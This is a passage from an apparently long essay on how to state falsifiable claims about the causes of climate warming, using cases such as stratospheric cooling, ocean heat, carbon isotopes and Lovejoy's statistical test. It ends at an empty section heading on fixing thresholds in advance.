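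The partisan's claim is falsifiable, because what the Stranger does is evidence of whether he works for the resistance. The partisan also admits that the arrests count against the claim, which the lunatic would never do. But he holds it without stated conditions, because he hasn't said what would refute it. Mitchell considered how long the partisan could keep this up before the belief became silly, and wrote, "I don't think one can say in advance." He thought that a sane person could hold a claim in this way, provided that he felt the full force of the evidence against it.

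The partisan is being reasonable up to a point. The night's conversation was evidence, and a commander working under cover would sometimes have to wear the wrong uniform. However, an informer would also have talked well and worn the uniform, and would have had even more reason to ask for trust no matter what. So the partisan needs to look for something that an informer would do and a commander would not. No exact number of arrests makes trust foolish, but he can still name a case in which it clearly would be. He could say, "If the police raid every safe house he knows about and none that he doesn't, I was wrong." His friends are entitled to a statement like this, since they will go to prison if his trust is misplaced.

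Mitchell would reply that the partisan has committed himself to trusting the Stranger and so will not test him. That may be a good answer in religion, but people don't make that kind of commitment to the sun or carbon dioxide. Someone who refuses out of loyalty to test a view about them is probably being loyal to other people who hold it.

### Four classes of statement

Claims about the climate usually fall into one of four classes, depending on the claim itself and what, if anything, its holder has said about giving it up. Both sceptics and people who accept human-caused warming make claims of each kind.

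| Class | From a sceptic | From someone who accepts human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiable, with a stated disconfirmer | "The sun caused most of the warming since 1950. If its output hasn't risen since then, I'm wrong." | "Greenhouse gases are driving temperatures up. If they fall over the next 20 years without a run of big eruptions, I'm wrong." |
| Falsifiable, with none stated | "It's the sun." | "It's us." |
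| Unfalsifiable in principle | "It's a natural cycle, but nobody knows how long or how strong." | "Climate change is behind whatever the weather does." |
| A stated condition that could never be met | "I'll accept it when you repeat the experiment on a second Earth with no people." | "I'll doubt it if glaciers cover New York in the next few years." |

Strictly speaking, the unknown cycle does exclude something, because no cycle could have caused the warming if there had been none. But the two sides usually agree that the surface has warmed. They disagree about the cause, and on that the statement excludes nothing. If temperatures rise, the cycle is on its way up, and if they level off, it has reached its peak. If nobody can find it in the ocean or the sun, it must work in some way that nobody has thought of. Such a cycle may exist, and somebody may even discover it, so a claim that nothing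 could refute can still be true. But the warming is no evidence for it, because a cycle with no stated length or strength would have fitted cooling equally well. (The Bayesian account reaches the same verdict with probabilities.)

A sceptic can easily fix a claim held without stated conditions by adding them. If a sceptic blames warming on the Pacific cycle described in the Department of Energy's 2025 report, with its stated length and starting date, the claim rules out the recent run of record years, so evidence can show it to be wrong.

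A condition can be impossible to meet in two ways. It may require something nobody can supply, such as a second Earth or the full understanding of the climate's mechanisms that Tracinski asked for in The Federalist. Or it may require something that would be easy to observe but wouldn't happen even if human-caused warming were false, such as glaciers in New York within a few years. If an ocean cycle had caused all the warming, the city would still be free of ice then, so the condition doesn't test the claim. A useful disconfirmer must have a fair chance of appearing if the claim is wrong.

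Three questions will sort most real statements.

1. If the claim were false, what might somebody observe that they would not observe if it were true? (Let the holder fill in any sizes and dates first.) If the answer is "nothing", the claim is unfalsifiable in principle.
2. Has the holder said which observation would make them give the claim up, or at least seriously doubt it? If not, they hold it without stated conditions.
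3. Could somebody make that observation within a reasonable time, and would it have a fair chance of turning up if the claim were false? If so, it is a stated disconfirmer. If not, the condition is one that could never be met.

Anyone may answer the first question, because it concerns the claim. Someone who holds the claim may be unable to think of an answer only for lack of imagination, and a critic can help by suggesting one: "Suppose satellites showed that the sun had dimmed slightly since 1980. Would that count against your view?" If the person says yes, the claim now has a stated disconfirming observation. If the person says no and adds a qualification, the critic should ask what the claim now amounts to, because repeated qualifications can leave it with no content, as they did the claim about the intangible gardener.

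The critic also has to ask each person separately what evidence would change their mind. Kellenberger (1969), in *The Falsification Challenge*, remarked that people who believe in God need not all agree on what their belief denies, as long as it denies something. Similarly, two people who both attribute warming to the sun might give up the idea on different evidence.

Some statements fall between the classes. Tracinski demanded accurate forecasts and gave a waiting time but no standard of accuracy, which is about half a condition. The Heritage Foundation's "not yet proven" is a claim about the evidence and could be false, but its writers need to say what evidence would be enough, because otherwise they could keep saying "not yet" indefinitely.

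### "Consistent with" the models

The same questions apply to climate scientists. Pielke (2008), in *The Consistent-With Chronicles*, collected reports in which scientists called recent observations "consistent with" climate models or with the expected effects of warming. The observations included hurricane trends, shifting jet streams, changed rainfall in the Arctic and the spread of unproductive areas of ocean. Pielke was not a sceptic about the human influence on climate. He asked which observations would be *inconsistent* with the models. If there were none, he argued, scientists told the public nothing by calling an observation consistent with them.

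Pielke kept getting the answer "no observations", though a few people proposed a change of 10 °C in a decade or the glaciation of New York. He thought these proposals helped make his point, and they do, because a model could be badly wrong without either happening.

His complaint has some merit. An observation is usually called consistent with a set of model runs if it falls within their spread, so consistency means less when the spread is wide. Pielke observed that some models projected more tropical cyclones worldwide and others fewer, so a change in either direction would fit some of them. One reader recalled a scientist in Quebec who said on a show that models had predicted the nearly snowless winter of 2006–07, then returned after the next winter's record snow to say they had predicted that too. If the reader remembered correctly, the audience learned nothing about the models from either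 appearance.

The climate modeller James Annan replied that no one was going to "falsify" the fact that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Pielke answered that Annan was perhaps changing the subject. Annan was right that the basic physics was not at stake, since scientists can measure absorption in a laboratory, whether or not climate models are correct. But Pielke had asked about the models' projections, which also depend on clouds, aerosols, the behaviour of the ocean and much else. A modeller who says that the physics is not at stake should also say which claims are. It helps to ask about a number, because an observation could show that climate sensitivity does not lie between 2.5 and 4 °C. No observation could show that climate sensitivity does not exist, because even a climate that did not respond to extra carbon dioxide would have a sensitivity of zero.

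Pielke went too far, though, in treating "no observations" as the scientists' answer. A reader called Jon said that current models or assumptions would be inconsistent with either a sustained fall in average global temperature over 20 years or sustained, significant warming of the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Another reader objected that 20 years of cooling was an unreasonable answer because it had no chance of happening. But an observation that would refute a claim will always look improbable to people who are confident of the claim. It is still a reasonable test if it would not be improbable were the claim false. Someone who blamed the warming on a 60-year ocean cycle, for example, should have expected about three decades of cooling once the cycle turned. A third reader had a better objection, asking whether "sustained" meant that every year had to be colder than the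 one before or only that the trend over all 20 years was downward. The same reader asked what would follow if temperatures stayed almost flat with no big volcanic eruption to explain it.

Other critics told Pielke that climate models predict trends only over long periods such as 30 years. This objection has some merit. One reader asked what anybody could observe in next week's weather that would be inconsistent with the approach of summer. Probably nothing, but the claim that summer is coming can still be tested over a longer period. Earlier that year, Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2008), in *Uncertainty, noise and the art of model-data comparison*, had discussed attempts by Pielke and the journalist John Tierney to test the IPCC's projections against the years 2000 to 2007. A later post on the same site, RealClimate (2008), called that period too short for a meaningful comparison of trends, but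 accepted that the 17 years in Pielke's newer comparison, for 1990 to 2007, were enough. It also pointed out that the IPCC publishes a range of projections, not a single line. A trend outside that range would be inconsistent with the projections, so the climate scientists had partly answered Pielke's question, at least for surface temperature.

Pielke noticed that nobody complained about short records when scientists used them to support the models. One of his examples used nine years of ocean data, although its authors warned that decadal variation was hard to rule out. He was right to object to the double standard. If eight years are too few to count against a projection, they are also too few to support it.

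Some critics also told Pielke that his question gave sceptics "talking points". He replied that a political programme that might collapse because somebody questioned a climate model would be frail. By the end of the discussion, he and Jon were much closer to agreement. Pielke wanted scientists to settle the variables, the values, the time period and the degree of certainty before making the observations, and Jon saw little in that for anyone to object to.

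### When facts threaten a belief

Some claims are vague because nobody has thought about them very hard. Others may become vague because the vagueness is useful. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, tested this idea in four experiments with some 570 people. (Campbell and Kay also ran the experiment with the two policy speeches.)

*Why People "Fly from Facts"* (Campbell and Friesen, 2015) describes an experiment with 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage. Participants read supposed research findings about children raised by same-sex couples. In one version the children did worse than other children, and in the other they did equally well. Participants on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings went against their position, and more likely to say their view was based on facts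 when the findings supported it.

Another experiment used 117 religious participants. Some read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, undermined religion, while the rest read that it did not. They then rated the importance of ten reasons for believing in God. According to Science on Religion's *When being unfalsifiable is a good thing*, seven of these were hard to test, such as the idea that a moral life would be impossible without God. The other three appealed to testable evidence. Highly religious people who had read that the discovery undermined religion gave the hard-to-test reasons more weight. The researchers acknowledged another possible explanation, as Patheos notes in *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?* (2014). The hard-to-test reasons may be the central ones, and people under attack may fall back on whatever is central.

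The two remaining experiments reversed the procedure by changing how testable a belief seemed and measuring how strongly people held it. In one, among 103 people of varying religiosity, the highly religious reported stronger beliefs after reading that science would never be able to test God's existence than after reading that one day it might. In the other, 179 Americans rated President Obama's performance in five areas, such as job creation. Reminding them that they could check much of his record against data reduced the gap between his supporters and his opponents in their ratings by about 40 per cent. If this holds for other subjects, just asking Bailey's question might make people on both sides a little less extreme.

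The participants changed which reasons they emphasised, or what kind of question they took the issue to be. The experiments did not show people rewriting a claim so that nothing could refute it, and none concerned the climate. Same-sex marriage is partly a moral question, so each answer was sensible on its own. The pattern is suspect because the answers depended on which findings participants had read, although the question was the same for everybody.

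Friesen sees the same shift in the American dispute over health insurance. Opponents of President Obama's reform predicted that premiums would soar and that the number of uninsured people would not fall. When these predictions turned out to be wrong, they began to argue that the government should not spend other people's money on insurance. In the climate dispute, a man might similarly oppose a carbon tax because he thinks the planet isn't warming and, once he accepts that it is, say that the tax was always wrong in principle. That is a good reason to oppose a tax, but if somebody had asked him earlier whether real warming would change his mind about the tax, he would have had to mention it then.

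The closest replications on record tested a related reaction, in which people who dislike a scientific finding decide that science cannot study the question. The psychologist Munro called this the "scientific impotence excuse". *The scientific impotence excuse in education* describes two experiments with trainee teachers in Germany. The trainees said whether they thought repeating a school year helps struggling pupils, read five summaries of research that either supported or contradicted this, and then rated whether scientific methods could answer the question. The first experiment, with 147 trainees, repeated an earlier one and got the same main result, which was that those who believed in repeating a year doubted science more when the research contradicted them. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the researchers had excluded 38 per cent of the people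 who finished, though under rules fixed in advance. In the second experiment, 152 trainees rated separately whether science *can* study the question and whether it is the right way to study it, and the researchers found no systematic effect. The reaction is probably real, but it doesn't appear reliably.

In both experiments the trainees also moved their beliefs towards the evidence, so someone who complains that science can't settle a question may be changing their mind at the same time.

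### Two defences of not naming a disconfirmer

People can't foresee all the evidence that might change their minds, which is a good reason for giving an incomplete list, but they should still be able to name something. In 1900, nobody asked about human-caused warming would have thought to mention satellites. Similarly, a detective who suspects the butler can't list every discovery that would clear him, because some depend on facts about the house that she hasn't learned yet. But she can say that proof he was in Edinburgh that night would clear him, and that other things might too.

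Unforeseen events can also make a condition unreliable. Suppose a climate scientist promises to abandon the claim of human-caused warming if temperatures fall for 20 years, and then a series of huge eruptions dims the sunlight. It would be silly to abandon the claim for that reason. But people know that volcanoes erupt, so the scientist could have made an exception for them at the start, as the one in the table does. If something truly unexpected happens, the scientist will have to explain why the condition no longer applies. Other people can then judge the explanation, which they could not do if no condition had been stated.

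The other defence is that most people rely on experts. Law believes the Big Bang happened about 13 or 14 billion years ago, and says he would switch immediately if scientists announced a new estimate of 16 billion. He doesn't need to name an observation of the sky, because he can observe the scientists' announcement. People who rely on climate experts can answer in the same way. Someone who accepts human-caused warming because the IPCC does could agree to reconsider if the IPCC reduced its estimate of the human share to less than half. A sceptic could name a researcher whose judgement they trust and agree to reconsider if that researcher comes to accept human-caused warming.

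Such people are in the partisan's position, with the experts as the Stranger, and they should also be able to say what would make them stop trusting those experts. Good answers would include forecasts that keep missing in the same direction and evidence that the experts had hidden data. They should not stop trusting the experts just because the experts changed their minds. A sceptic who trusts a researcher until the researcher accepts human-caused warming, and then decides that someone must have paid the researcher to accept it, was not relying on that researcher's judgement.

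## Choose observations that tell the rival explanations apart

A person can name a condition in good faith and still choose one that can't tell the rival explanations apart. Suppose a house has been unusually warm all winter. One owner thinks somebody turned up the boiler, and the other thinks the new insulation on the loft floor is working. Measuring the living-room temperature wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict a warm living room. Measuring the loft temperature would help, because a hotter boiler would make the loft warmer, but insulation would make it colder.

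A useful disconfirming observation is therefore probable under one explanation and improbable under its rival. The bigger the difference between the two probabilities, the more the observation should change people's minds, and the Bayesian account quantifies this. Which observation to choose also depends on which rival someone has in mind. The temperature in the loft can show whether insulation or the boiler is warming the house, but not whether the heat comes from the boiler or a wood stove.

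### Evidence that fits both explanations

Much of the evidence people cite about the cause of the warming, like the living-room thermometer, doesn't tell the rival explanations apart. Someone who blames the sun expects a hot summer, or the melting glaciers on Bailey's list, just as much as someone who blames greenhouse gases. The climate blog ClimateSight pointed out in 2010 that 90 per cent of observed changes in nature, such as earlier flowering, were in the direction that warming would produce. The blog used this to answer people who distrust the thermometers, and it is a good answer to them, but it doesn't show what caused the warming.

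Sceptics make the same mistake when they argue that the climate has always changed. People who accept human-caused warming agree that it has. A more specific finding would carry some weight, such as evidence that the whole planet has often warmed by 1 °C in a century without human influence.

The tropical "hotspot" is a less obvious example of an observation that may not tell the explanations apart. Climate models predict that the air several kilometres above the tropics will warm faster than the surface, and some records do not show this. A reader of the blog ClimateSight argued that the hotspot was the true fingerprint of carbon dioxide and that it was missing. The blog's author, Kate, replied that models predict a very similar hotspot when the sun causes the warming. If she is right, a missing hotspot points to a problem with the models or the measurements (people still argue about which),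 but it counts equally against warming by the sun and by carbon dioxide.

Volcanic eruptions provide a good test of claim 3, about sensitivity. IPCC's *The Nature of Earth Science* (2007) notes that nobody can run a controlled experiment on the whole planet, but that the cooling and drying after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo provided key tests of climate models. The size of such cooling is evidence about how strongly the climate responds to a disturbance, but it doesn't show what has caused the warming since 1950.

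### The upper atmosphere

The stratosphere is the planet's nearest equivalent to the loft. It begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, above the layer that contains the weather (the troposphere), and ends at about 50 kilometres. In 1967 the climatologists Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald raised carbon dioxide in a simple computer model from 150 parts per million to 300 and then to 600. The troposphere warmed, the stratosphere cooled, and the cooling grew with height. Long records of the upper stratosphere did not yet exist, as Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* recounts, so they could not have fitted their model to such records.

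The loft analogy is inexact. *Stratospheric cooling explained* (Jeevanjee, 2026) describes a balance in which ozone heats the stratosphere by absorbing ultraviolet sunlight, while carbon dioxide cools it by emitting infrared radiation to space. Adding carbon dioxide increases this emission, so the stratosphere cools. In models, the cooling per doubling of carbon dioxide rises from almost nothing at the bottom of the stratosphere to about 10 °C at the top.

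*A New Study Explains How Carbon Dioxide Cools the Upper Atmosphere* (Columbia Climate School, 2026) describes a theory, published by three Columbia University researchers in May 2026, that explains this pattern with a few equations. Under the theory, each doubling of carbon dioxide cools the top of the stratosphere by 8 °C. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 347 parts per million in 1986 to 426.8, or three-tenths of a doubling on the logarithmic scale, so the theory implies about 2.4 °C of cooling at the top and less lower down. Columbia Climate School puts the stratosphere's actual cooling since the mid-1980s at roughly 2 °C, more than ten times what would have happened without human emissions of carbon dioxide.

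A brighter sun would have warmed the upper stratosphere rather than cooled it, because ozone there would have absorbed more ultraviolet. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the sun's 11-year cycle changes this by roughly a quarter of a watt. Long-lived greenhouse gases, less the effect of aerosols, have added about 2.6 watts. To add as much, the sun would have had to brighten by about ten times as much as it does over a cycle. Satellites already detect the 11-year cycle in the upper stratosphere, so they would almost certainly have detected a change that large.

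Internal variability is harder to exclude, because the ocean and atmosphere can produce many patterns. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, tested whether internal variability could produce this one. They took satellite temperatures from 1986 to 2022 for six layers of air, centred at heights from 3 to 45 kilometres. They also used two sets of simulations from nine climate models. The first set, of 32 runs, included the human and natural influences of the period, and the average of these runs gave the fingerprint, a pattern of warming and cooling by latitude and height. In the second set, which covered 4,050 simulated years, nothing outside the climate system changed from year to year, so any swings were internal.

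The researchers measured how quickly the real atmosphere had come to resemble the fingerprint. They divided this by the typical size of 37-year drifts towards or away from the fingerprint in the undisturbed simulations. A ratio above 3 is unlikely to come from internal variability alone. The troposphere alone gave 4.6 to 6.6, depending on the dataset, and adding the lower stratosphere gave 6.7 to 9.0. With all six layers, the ratio was 37 to 39. The upper layers raise the ratio so much because they have cooled by 1 to 2 °C while their natural swings are small. Those swings also warm some latitudes and cool others, whereas the fingerprint has cooling at every latitude.

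The simulated swings come from models, so a sceptic can ask whether real ones are larger. Real swings would have to be more than ten times larger than the simulated ones to hide the fingerprint, and Santer and colleagues found no sign of such an error. They did find that the upper stratosphere cools significantly more in the models than in the satellite data, which they think is probably due to errors in the forcings. Only one research group supplies temperature maps at these heights, and all three datasets use them, so the datasets' close agreement is not independent confirmation.

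The ratio of 38 compares the fingerprint only with internal variability, so the sun has to be excluded separately. More importantly, the temperature of the stratosphere is largely independent of the surface, so its cooling doesn't measure how much of the surface warming people caused. A sceptic could accept every number in the study, and agree that carbon dioxide has cooled the stratosphere, but still think that an ocean cycle caused 60 per cent of the surface warming. The researchers claim "incontrovertible evidence of human effects on the thermal structure" of the atmosphere, which is a weaker claim than that people caused most of the warming.

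Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, asked how early the test could have worked. They assumed that accurate monitoring of the atmosphere had begun in 1860 and that the models' forcings, responses and natural swings were realistic. Carbon dioxide rose by only 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, but cooling of the upper stratosphere would still have stood out from natural swings by about 1885, or by 1894 with measurements from northern mid-latitudes alone. Warming of the troposphere would not have stood out until the second half of the twentieth century.

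Fleming (2025), in *Counterfactual history*, objected that nobody in the nineteenth century had the instruments or the theory, and compared the exercise to giving the Confederacy modern weapons. That is a fair historical objection. The study also isn't new evidence about the cause of warming, because there are no stratospheric measurements from 1885 to compare with the simulations. But it is a good guide to choosing an observation, since on these assumptions measuring one layer of air could have given an answer more than half a century earlier than measuring another.

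### A sceptical use of the same test

The Department of Energy's 2025 report used this fingerprint to argue against human-caused warming. In a passage quoted in *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature* (Santer, 2026), the report said that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000, which was "not apparently consistent with the anthropogenic fingerprint". This was a good kind of observation to choose, because if the stratosphere as a whole had warmed while carbon dioxide rose, climate scientists would have had a serious problem.

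But the upper stratosphere went on cooling. The report's claim concerns the lowest part of the stratosphere, about 15 to 20 kilometres up. Chemicals that people released had destroyed some of the ozone there, which also cooled the air. In 2010 ClimateSight attributed about half of the stratosphere's cooling to lost ozone. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that cooling in the lowest part weakened as the ozone began to recover, and that climate models can reproduce the change.

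Even in the lowest layer, the warming appears to have been a mistake. The report gave no data or references for it, according to an abstract in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #36 2026* (2026), and its source seems to be an unpublished graph of the tropics. Koonin had shown the graph, which had warming of about 0.27 °C per decade, in a talk. RealClimate's *Koonin’s Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026) reports that the measured trends are within 0.1 °C per decade of zero and that Christy, one of Koonin's co-authors, confirmed that the graph's data were wrong. The department had not corrected the report when the University of East Anglia described the dispute in February 2026. The bad graph doesn't refute the rest of the report, but anyone who offered stratospheric warming as evidence against the human fingerprint should count cooling there as evidence for it.

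### Heat in the ocean

An ocean cycle can warm the air by releasing stored heat, as happens in an El Niño. If this explained the long-term warming, the ocean as a whole should have lost heat, but it has gained a great deal.

The surplus of 1.04 watts per square metre that Forster and colleagues estimated for 2006–2025 comes to about 33 million joules per square metre in a year. Warming all the air above a square metre by 1 °C takes about 10 million joules, so one year's surplus could warm the entire atmosphere by about 3 °C if it all stayed in the air. About nine-tenths of it goes into the sea instead.

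This is strong evidence against the idea that the ocean is warming the air by giving up heat. It doesn't help distinguish greenhouse gases from the sun as the cause, because a brighter sun would heat the ocean too. It also doesn't rule out a natural cycle that reduces cloud and so lets in more sunlight. Spencer, another of the five authors, has proposed that cloud cover declined for natural reasons, and once challenged colleagues to name one peer-reviewed paper that had "ruled out natural, internal climate cycles" as the main cause of the warming.

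dana1981 (2011), in *How We Know Recent Global Warming Is Not Natural*, answered that a loss of cloud would not cool the upper atmosphere. That is a good reply to someone who thinks carbon dioxide does nothing, but carbon dioxide could be cooling the stratosphere while fewer clouds warm the ground. A reader of the post complained that Spencer's hypothesis could not be falsified until he specified a mechanism. Another suggested an observation, which was that instruments on the ground should have recorded more sunlight. This is a sensible start, though cleaner air would also let more sunlight through, so researchers would have to separate the two. The Department of Energy's report, as Curry summarises it, stresses a decline in cloud and in the planet's reflectivity since 2015 and discusses natural contributions to it. Even if that decline were wholly natural, it began much too late to explain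 most of the warming since 1950.

### Nights and days

Faster warming at night than by day used to be a popular fingerprint of greenhouse warming. Greenhouse gases trap heat day and night, but the sun shines only by day, so a brighter sun or a loss of low cloud should warm the days more. dana1981 used this argument against Spencer too.

A narrowing gap between day and night temperatures is now a weak test for greenhouse warming. When Bailey wrote in 2015, days and nights had recently been warming at about the same rate. One reasonable explanation is that thickening aerosols had narrowed the gap by dimming the sunlight, and the days caught up when the air later cleared. Cities, clouds and soil moisture also affect the gap. But if so many things can widen or narrow it, neither a shrinking gap nor a steady one is much more probable under one explanation of the warming than under the other. Climate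 scientists who counted the narrowing as evidence for greenhouse warming should accept that they lost some of that evidence when it stopped.

### The isotopes of carbon

Carbon isotopes test an earlier step in the argument, whether the extra carbon dioxide came from people. Most carbon atoms are carbon-12. About one in ninety is the slightly heavier carbon-13, and a minute fraction are carbon-14, which is radioactive and decays over thousands of years. Plants contain a slightly smaller share of carbon-13 than the air does, and so do coal and oil, which formed from ancient plants and algae. Coal and oil are also far too old to have any carbon-14 left.

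Burning them should therefore lower the share of both isotopes in the air. Carbon from volcanoes lacks carbon-14 as well, but it is not short of carbon-13 to anything like the same degree, and nor is carbon from the sea. The share of carbon-13 has fallen. *Toward defining the Anthropocene onset using a rapid increase in anthropogenic fingerprints*, which draws on 388 records from 137 sites, includes an Antarctic one in which the fall accompanies a rise in carbon dioxide, dated to 1882. (Carbon-14 is harder to use after the 1950s, when nuclear tests added a lot of it to the air.)

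A sceptic who thinks a warming sea released the extra carbon dioxide should find the isotope evidence hard to explain. It won't change the mind of a sceptic who accepts that people emitted the gas but doubts that it has had much effect, because isotopes show only where the carbon came from.

### Lovejoy's attempt to reject natural variability

The physicist Shaun Lovejoy, of McGill University, tried to show, without using a climate model, that the warming was too large to be natural. He wanted to avoid the argument over human fingerprints. He published the analysis in 2014 and summarised it in Eos in October 2015.

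Lovejoy first estimated how much warming there was to explain. He plotted NASA's global temperatures for 1880 to 2013 against the warming effect of carbon dioxide, which he used as a stand-in for all human influences because they have grown together with the world economy. The points fell close to a straight line with a slope of 2.33 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. The total warming along that line was about 1 °C, and he used the scatter around it, about ±0.11 °C, to estimate natural year-to-year variability.

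He then asked how often temperature changes naturally by 1 °C in 125 years. Reconstructions of temperature from 1500 until the late nineteenth century suggested that changes over periods this long had a standard deviation of about 0.2 °C, so a rise of 1 °C is five standard deviations. If natural changes followed the bell curve, the chance of one so large would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 3,000,000.

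However, extremes in the climate are more common than the bell curve implies, so Lovejoy assumed that the chance of a large swing falls with the fifth power of its size. A swing twice as large is then 32 (2⁵) times rarer. (On the bell curve, a swing of 5 standard deviations is more than 20,000 times rarer than one of 2.5.) This assumption raised the probability more than a hundredfold, to at most 1 in 1,000. Lovejoy rejected natural causes with 99.9 per cent confidence and declared that "the scientific debate is now over".

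He applied the same method to the slow warming after 1998. A natural cooling of about 0.3 °C had hidden the human warming, and he calculated that such coolings happen every 20 to 50 years. This is a better explanation from natural variability than most, because he worked out how unusual the cooling would have to be.

In *Climate closure*, Curry thought Lovejoy's argument was easy to fault. Her best objection is that the IPCC's claim concerns the warming since 1950, while Lovejoy's test starts in 1880. She put about 40 per cent of the warming before 1950, and the odds would be different for a period of 65 years. She also objected that the ocean varies over centuries and millennia, that the sun varies over decades and centuries, and that large eruptions come in clusters. Lovejoy's method covers part of this, because his data include any temperature changes that the sun, the ocean and volcanoes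 caused between 1500 and the late nineteenth century. But fewer than four centuries of data can't reveal much about a cycle that takes a thousand years.

Friedman (2014), in *two problems with 1 claim*, developed that point. Suppose some natural process can warm the planet by 1 °C in a century, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any given year. The probability that it never started between 1500 and 1875 is 0.999³⁷⁵, or about 69 per cent. Lovejoy's data would then contain no trace of it, and no assumption about the shape of the curve could make up for that, because a separate process need not follow the same curve. Friedman cited a Greenland ice core showing local warming of more than 10 °C within 40 years, though he acknowledged that this figure was not global.

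Lovejoy replied under the post that he had stated his assumption openly, that there was independent evidence for it, and that the extremes would have to be implausibly strong to overturn his result. Friedman answered that somebody who had run the same analysis in 1880 would have concluded that a rise of 1 °C over the next century was very unlikely. The rise happened because industry was a new cause, which could not have been detected from earlier temperatures. A new natural cause could not be detected that way either. Friedman did think there were other good reasons to believe that some of the warming was human-caused. He also pointed out that news stories had misread a 1 in 100 chance of seeing such warming if its causes are natural as a 1 in 100 chance that its causes are natural.

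Another reader questioned the data, because reconstructions from tree rings and similar evidence may smooth out real temperature swings. Modern thermometer readings would then look alarming by comparison even if nothing unusual had happened. Lovejoy's result can be no more reliable than the reconstructions he used.

The statistical model matters as well. A warm decade makes the next one more likely to be warm, and a climate with a long memory of this kind can drift far by chance. *Statistical significance of rising and oscillatory trends in global ocean and land* (2013) shows that a trend's significance depends on the model of natural noise, but also that researchers can test those models against the data, which seem to favour long memory. Imbers, Lopez and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the robustness of the anthropogenic climate change detection statements*, tried both short-memory and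 long-memory models and detected a human influence in every case. This makes Lovejoy's conclusion more credible, though it doesn't answer Friedman.

Rejecting chance also leaves the cause open. *Long-Term Instrumental and Reconstructed Temperature Records Contradict Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Lüdecke, 2011) applied a similar test to five northern weather stations with more than 200 years of data and to two temperature reconstructions of about 2,000 years. It also found the steepest century of warming, the twentieth, too improbable to be a natural fluctuation. But the steepest fall, in the nineteenth century, was about as large and just as improbable, so Lüdecke concluded that some outside influence had caused both and suggested the sun's magnetic field. Five local stations are a poor guide to the whole planet, and the solar explanation has its own problems, but his reasoning shows that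 ruling out chance does not establish a human cause. Lovejoy likewise said in a McGill University press release that rejecting one hypothesis can't generally establish another, though he thought that in this case it made the other much more credible.

Lovejoy rejected only the idea that *all* the warming was natural, so his test doesn't rule out a mix of natural and human causes, and neither does stratospheric cooling. *Climate Change Attribution Using Empirical Decomposition of Climatic Data* (2012), for example, attributes 0.32 °C of the 0.5 °C of warming since 1970, or about 60 per cent, to natural cycles of 20 and 60 years, and accepts a human trend of 0.66 °C per century.

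Temperatures after 2000 can tell the explanations apart, because the cycles have stated lengths. Cycles of 20 and 60 years take away over one 30-year period whatever they added over the previous one. If they added about 0.3 °C between 1970 and 2000, they should remove about 0.3 °C by 2030, while people, on this explanation, add only 0.2 °C. The planet should therefore have cooled slightly since 2000, but it has had its warmest years on record. The explanation was a good one to test, and the observations so far count heavily against it.

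### Two lists of disconfirmers

The observations below would count against human-caused warming. Claim 2 is that people caused most of the warming, and claim 3 is that climate sensitivity is high enough to matter.

| Observation | Claim it hits |
|---|---|
| The stratosphere between 25 and 50 kilometres warms for decades while carbon dioxide keeps rising. | 2, because carbon dioxide would not be acting as the theory requires. |
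| The ocean as a whole turns out to have lost heat while the air warmed. | 2, in favour of an ocean cycle. |
| Satellites prove to have missed a large, lasting rise in the sun's output. | 2, in favour of the sun. |
| Isotopes show that most of the extra carbon dioxide came from the sea or volcanoes. | 2, because people would not have added the gas. The gas could still be warming the planet, so 3 survives. |
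| Better reconstructions reveal several global swings of 1 °C in a century since 1500. | 2, though only weakly, because a common kind of event can still have a new cause. |
| Several independent methods put climate sensitivity well below 1.5 °C. | 3, and also 2 if the figure is so low that people could not have caused most of the warming. |

The next list is for natural explanations. All but the last entry hit a rival to claim 2.

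| Observation | What it hits |
|---|---|
| The upper stratosphere cools while the troposphere warms. | The sun as the main cause of the warming (claim 2). |
| The surface keeps warming for decades after the sun's output has stopped rising. | The sun again (claim 2), unless its defender has stated a longer delay. |
| The ocean gains heat while the air warms. | An ocean that warms the air by releasing heat (claim 2). |
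| Warming continues after a cycle of stated length should have turned. | That cycle as the main cause (claim 2). |
| Cloud records since 1950 show no natural decline large enough to explain the warming. | Clouds as the main cause (claim 2). |
| The upper stratosphere soon stops cooling once deep cuts in emissions take effect. | Any explanation in which carbon dioxide has no effect on the atmosphere (claim 2). |
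| After the next great eruption, the surface cools as much as high-sensitivity models predict. | The view that sensitivity is low (claim 3). |

The first four observations in the second list have already been made, and the cloud records are still disputed. The entry about emission cuts comes from *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation*, which suggests looking for their early effect in the stratosphere because natural variability and the ocean's slow response would hide it at the surface. None of the observations in either list is evidence about whether the harm will be large or whether a policy is wise.

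Human-caused warming is one claim, so every entry about claim 2 in the first table would count against it. "Natural" covers several explanations, and most entries in the second table would count against only one of them. A sceptic can switch from the sun to an ocean cycle and then to clouds, and each change may be an honest response to evidence. It is therefore best to ask which natural cause a sceptic has in mind before choosing what to observe. If the answer is a mixture, the sceptic needs to say roughly how much of the warming each part explains, because almost nothing in the table would rule out a small contribution from the sun.

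## Fix the threshold and the length of record before the data arrive

A climate scientist asked what would count against human-caused warming may answer, "If it stopped warming." Two people who accept that answer could still disagree about whether warming had stopped. NASA's data, which RealClimate used, show the surface warming by 0.19 °C per decade from 1999 to 2008, almost exactly the rate the IPCC had projected. HadCRUT3, the Met Office and University of East Anglia dataset, shows 0.07 °C per decade over the same ten years.

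The answer therefore needs a dataset, a start date, a length of record and a threshold, meaning a trend below which the speaker will agree that the warming has stopped. Someone who chooses these after seeing the temperatures can usually find a combination that supports their view.

### How long the record has to be

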